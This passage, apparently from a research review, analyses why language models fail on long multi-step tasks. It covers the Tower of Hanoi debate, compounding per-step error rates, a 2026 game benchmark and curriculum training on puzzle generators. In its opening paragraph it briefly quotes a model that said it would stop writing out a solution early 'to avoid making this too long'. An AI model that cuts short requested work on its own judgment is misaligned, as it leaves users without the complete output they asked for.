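Lawsen also argues that writing out every move could exceed the limit on a model's output. At about 10 tokens (pieces of text) per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for up to about 12 disks. But the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse there. Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move with eight disks typically comes after only 40 to 50 of the 255 moves, which stopping early wouldn't explain.

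When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The same program works for any number of disks, so the size of the puzzle hardly matters here. This experiment measures whether a model knows a method, while the other measures whether it can apply the method hundreds of times without a mistake.

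### A constant error rate can look like a cliff

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can't correct its mistakes, it completes $T$ steps with probability

$$P = p^T.$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with 99% accuracy is no worse at the hundredth step than at the first, but it fails most 100-step tasks. A small improvement in accuracy also looks like a large jump in ability. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% lifts success on 100 steps from 37% to 61%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out how long a task can be for a given success rate $s$. Solving $p^H = s$ gives

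$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% success rate, this length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

This calculation shows that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi could happen without a sudden loss of ability. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and none of 25 with nine. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so a success rate of 18.2% corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, the model would succeed 43% of the time with seven disks and 3% with nine, and it would have about a 43% chance of failing all 25 nine-disk attempts.

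The curve looks steep partly because it measures size in disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. Success can fall by up to 25 percentage points per disk but by no more than 0.7 points per move, so the same results are much smoother when the distance between tasks is measured in moves rather than disks.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

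Some of Shojaee and colleagues' results don't fit a constant error rate per move, although one could explain the collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move after about 100 moves with 10 disks but before the 50th with 12. If the error rate were the same at both sizes, the first mistake would come at about the same point on average. The model also solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, but it made its first mistake at about the fourth move of the 11-move river puzzle. The error rate therefore depends on the puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

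DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed with random word choice turned off, and in some puzzles it collapsed slightly earlier. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but not a steady error rate, because a model that always gives the same answer can still make mistakes at a steady rate over a long solution.

In a more direct test, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave language models the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and a correct position, and checked only their next move. The error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased. More disks don't seem to make a single move harder, so failures in longer solutions must come from the number of moves or from what happens along the way.

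*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes separating these causes by comparing two runs, one in which the agent continues from its own work and one in which its earlier mistakes have been repaired. If the agent does better after the repairs, its own mistakes were making later steps harder. The paper describes an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that varied the number of mistakes in the history while keeping its length fixed. Models were more accurate after histories with fewer mistakes.

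*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, a constant error rate predicts $0.758^4 \approx 33\%$, but the model succeeded on only 22%. The paper suggests that agents persist in their mistakes. But if every step has to be right, clustered mistakes should raise the success rate, because they leave more attempts with no mistakes. More likely, the steps in the longer tasks were harder. GLM-4.5 Air's results fit this explanation, since the share of attempts that ended before it completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

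Other models' success rates fell less on long tasks than a constant error rate would predict. Across all ten models, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, whereas the predicted rate for long tasks, the short-task average raised to the fourth power, is about 34%. The average on very long tasks was 52.1%, so success didn't keep falling with length.

### Small and large changes in a 2026 game world

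The models tested on the school questions, competition problems and puzzles date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may respond differently to the same edits. *GTAGym* tested six models available in late 2026. GPT-6-Astra, using software that manages its history, did best. It scored 70.9% on 150 tasks, compared with 89.8% for three experienced human players. It completed every walking and indoor task, but only 25% of the tasks about escaping pursuers and 8% of those about flying. These categories differ in too many ways to show how success changes with any one parameter.

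Another experiment comes closer to testing this by varying how long GPT-6.1-Sol could hold down a key before seeing the next screenshot. The model completed 66.3% of 103 tasks with a limit of 0.5 seconds, 62.1% with 1 second and 60.5% with 2 seconds, so halving or doubling the 1-second limit made little difference.

Keeping the game running while the model computed its next action had a much larger effect, reducing the success rate from 62.1% to 39.8%. The model failed every task that involved following someone, stopping a moving target or escaping pursuers, but it still completed all the walking and indoor tasks. Although this is a single setting, it isn't a small change to the task, because the average game time per task rose from 57 seconds to 448. Most of the added time passed while the model computed its actions.

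### What training on adjustable generators transfers

Stojanovski and colleagues report what they call difficulty cliffs. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 72 percentage points on code and 34 on graph problems between the easy and hard settings. But showing that accuracy falls suddenly rather than steadily would require testing several settings in between.

In one experiment that used the generators for training, a small model learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones as it improved. It learned faster and reached a higher final score than a model that practised on all lengths from the start.

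Training on one kind of puzzle often helped with others. After practice on algorithmic puzzles, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry. Some scores fell slightly. For example, training on algebra lowered the model's score on a set of visual pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. Training on mathematical generators raised its score on MATH, the collection that Huang and colleagues edited, by 9.7 points, but a similar model gained only 1.1. Both models gained 0.5 points, well within the margin of error, on GSM8K, the source of the questions in *GSM-Symbolic*.

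Zeng and colleagues adjust the difficulty of each environment separately. They raise the top level by one when the model solves at least 90% of the problems at that level, as in the adaptive curricula for game agents. Fixed ranges worked less well. Training on levels 0 and 1 stopped helping once the model had mastered them, while a range of 0 to 100 gave it few problems of suitable difficulty.

After 400 rounds of training on 256 environments, the highest levels models had reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so the same level can differ greatly in difficulty from one environment to another. Even a fixed range of 0 to 20, which covers all of these levels, gave worse results than adjusting the difficulty of each environment separately. This result supports matching difficulty to the model, but it doesn't show that the levels have to be smooth, because Zeng and colleagues didn't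 compare smooth levels with rugged ones.

Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Results improved with every increase in the number of training environments. A single environment can produce unlimited problems, so the benefit came from variety rather than the amount of data.

Training on all 400 environments raised one model's average score on six outside tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computation. However, the model had already stopped improving on its original data, so this was a weak baseline. In a fairer comparison, which started from a model without such training, training on the environments still led to a score about 2 points higher than training on 103,000 mathematics problems.

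In *GTAGym*, Qwen3.8-27B trained on 50 generated walking routes between 89 and 131 metres long. Its success rate on new walking tasks rose from 54.2% to 72.9%, while its average across all other categories rose only from 31.8% to 34.8%. It improved on climbing and water tasks, stayed the same on driving and flying, and fell from 73.6% to 68.1% on shooting. When an action wasn't working, the untrained model often repeated it, while the trained one tried something else. This is one skill that could carry over to other kinds of task.

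The trained model also completed 23 of 100 tasks in the original commercial game, up from 15. If the two sets of attempts are treated as independent, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it could be due to chance.
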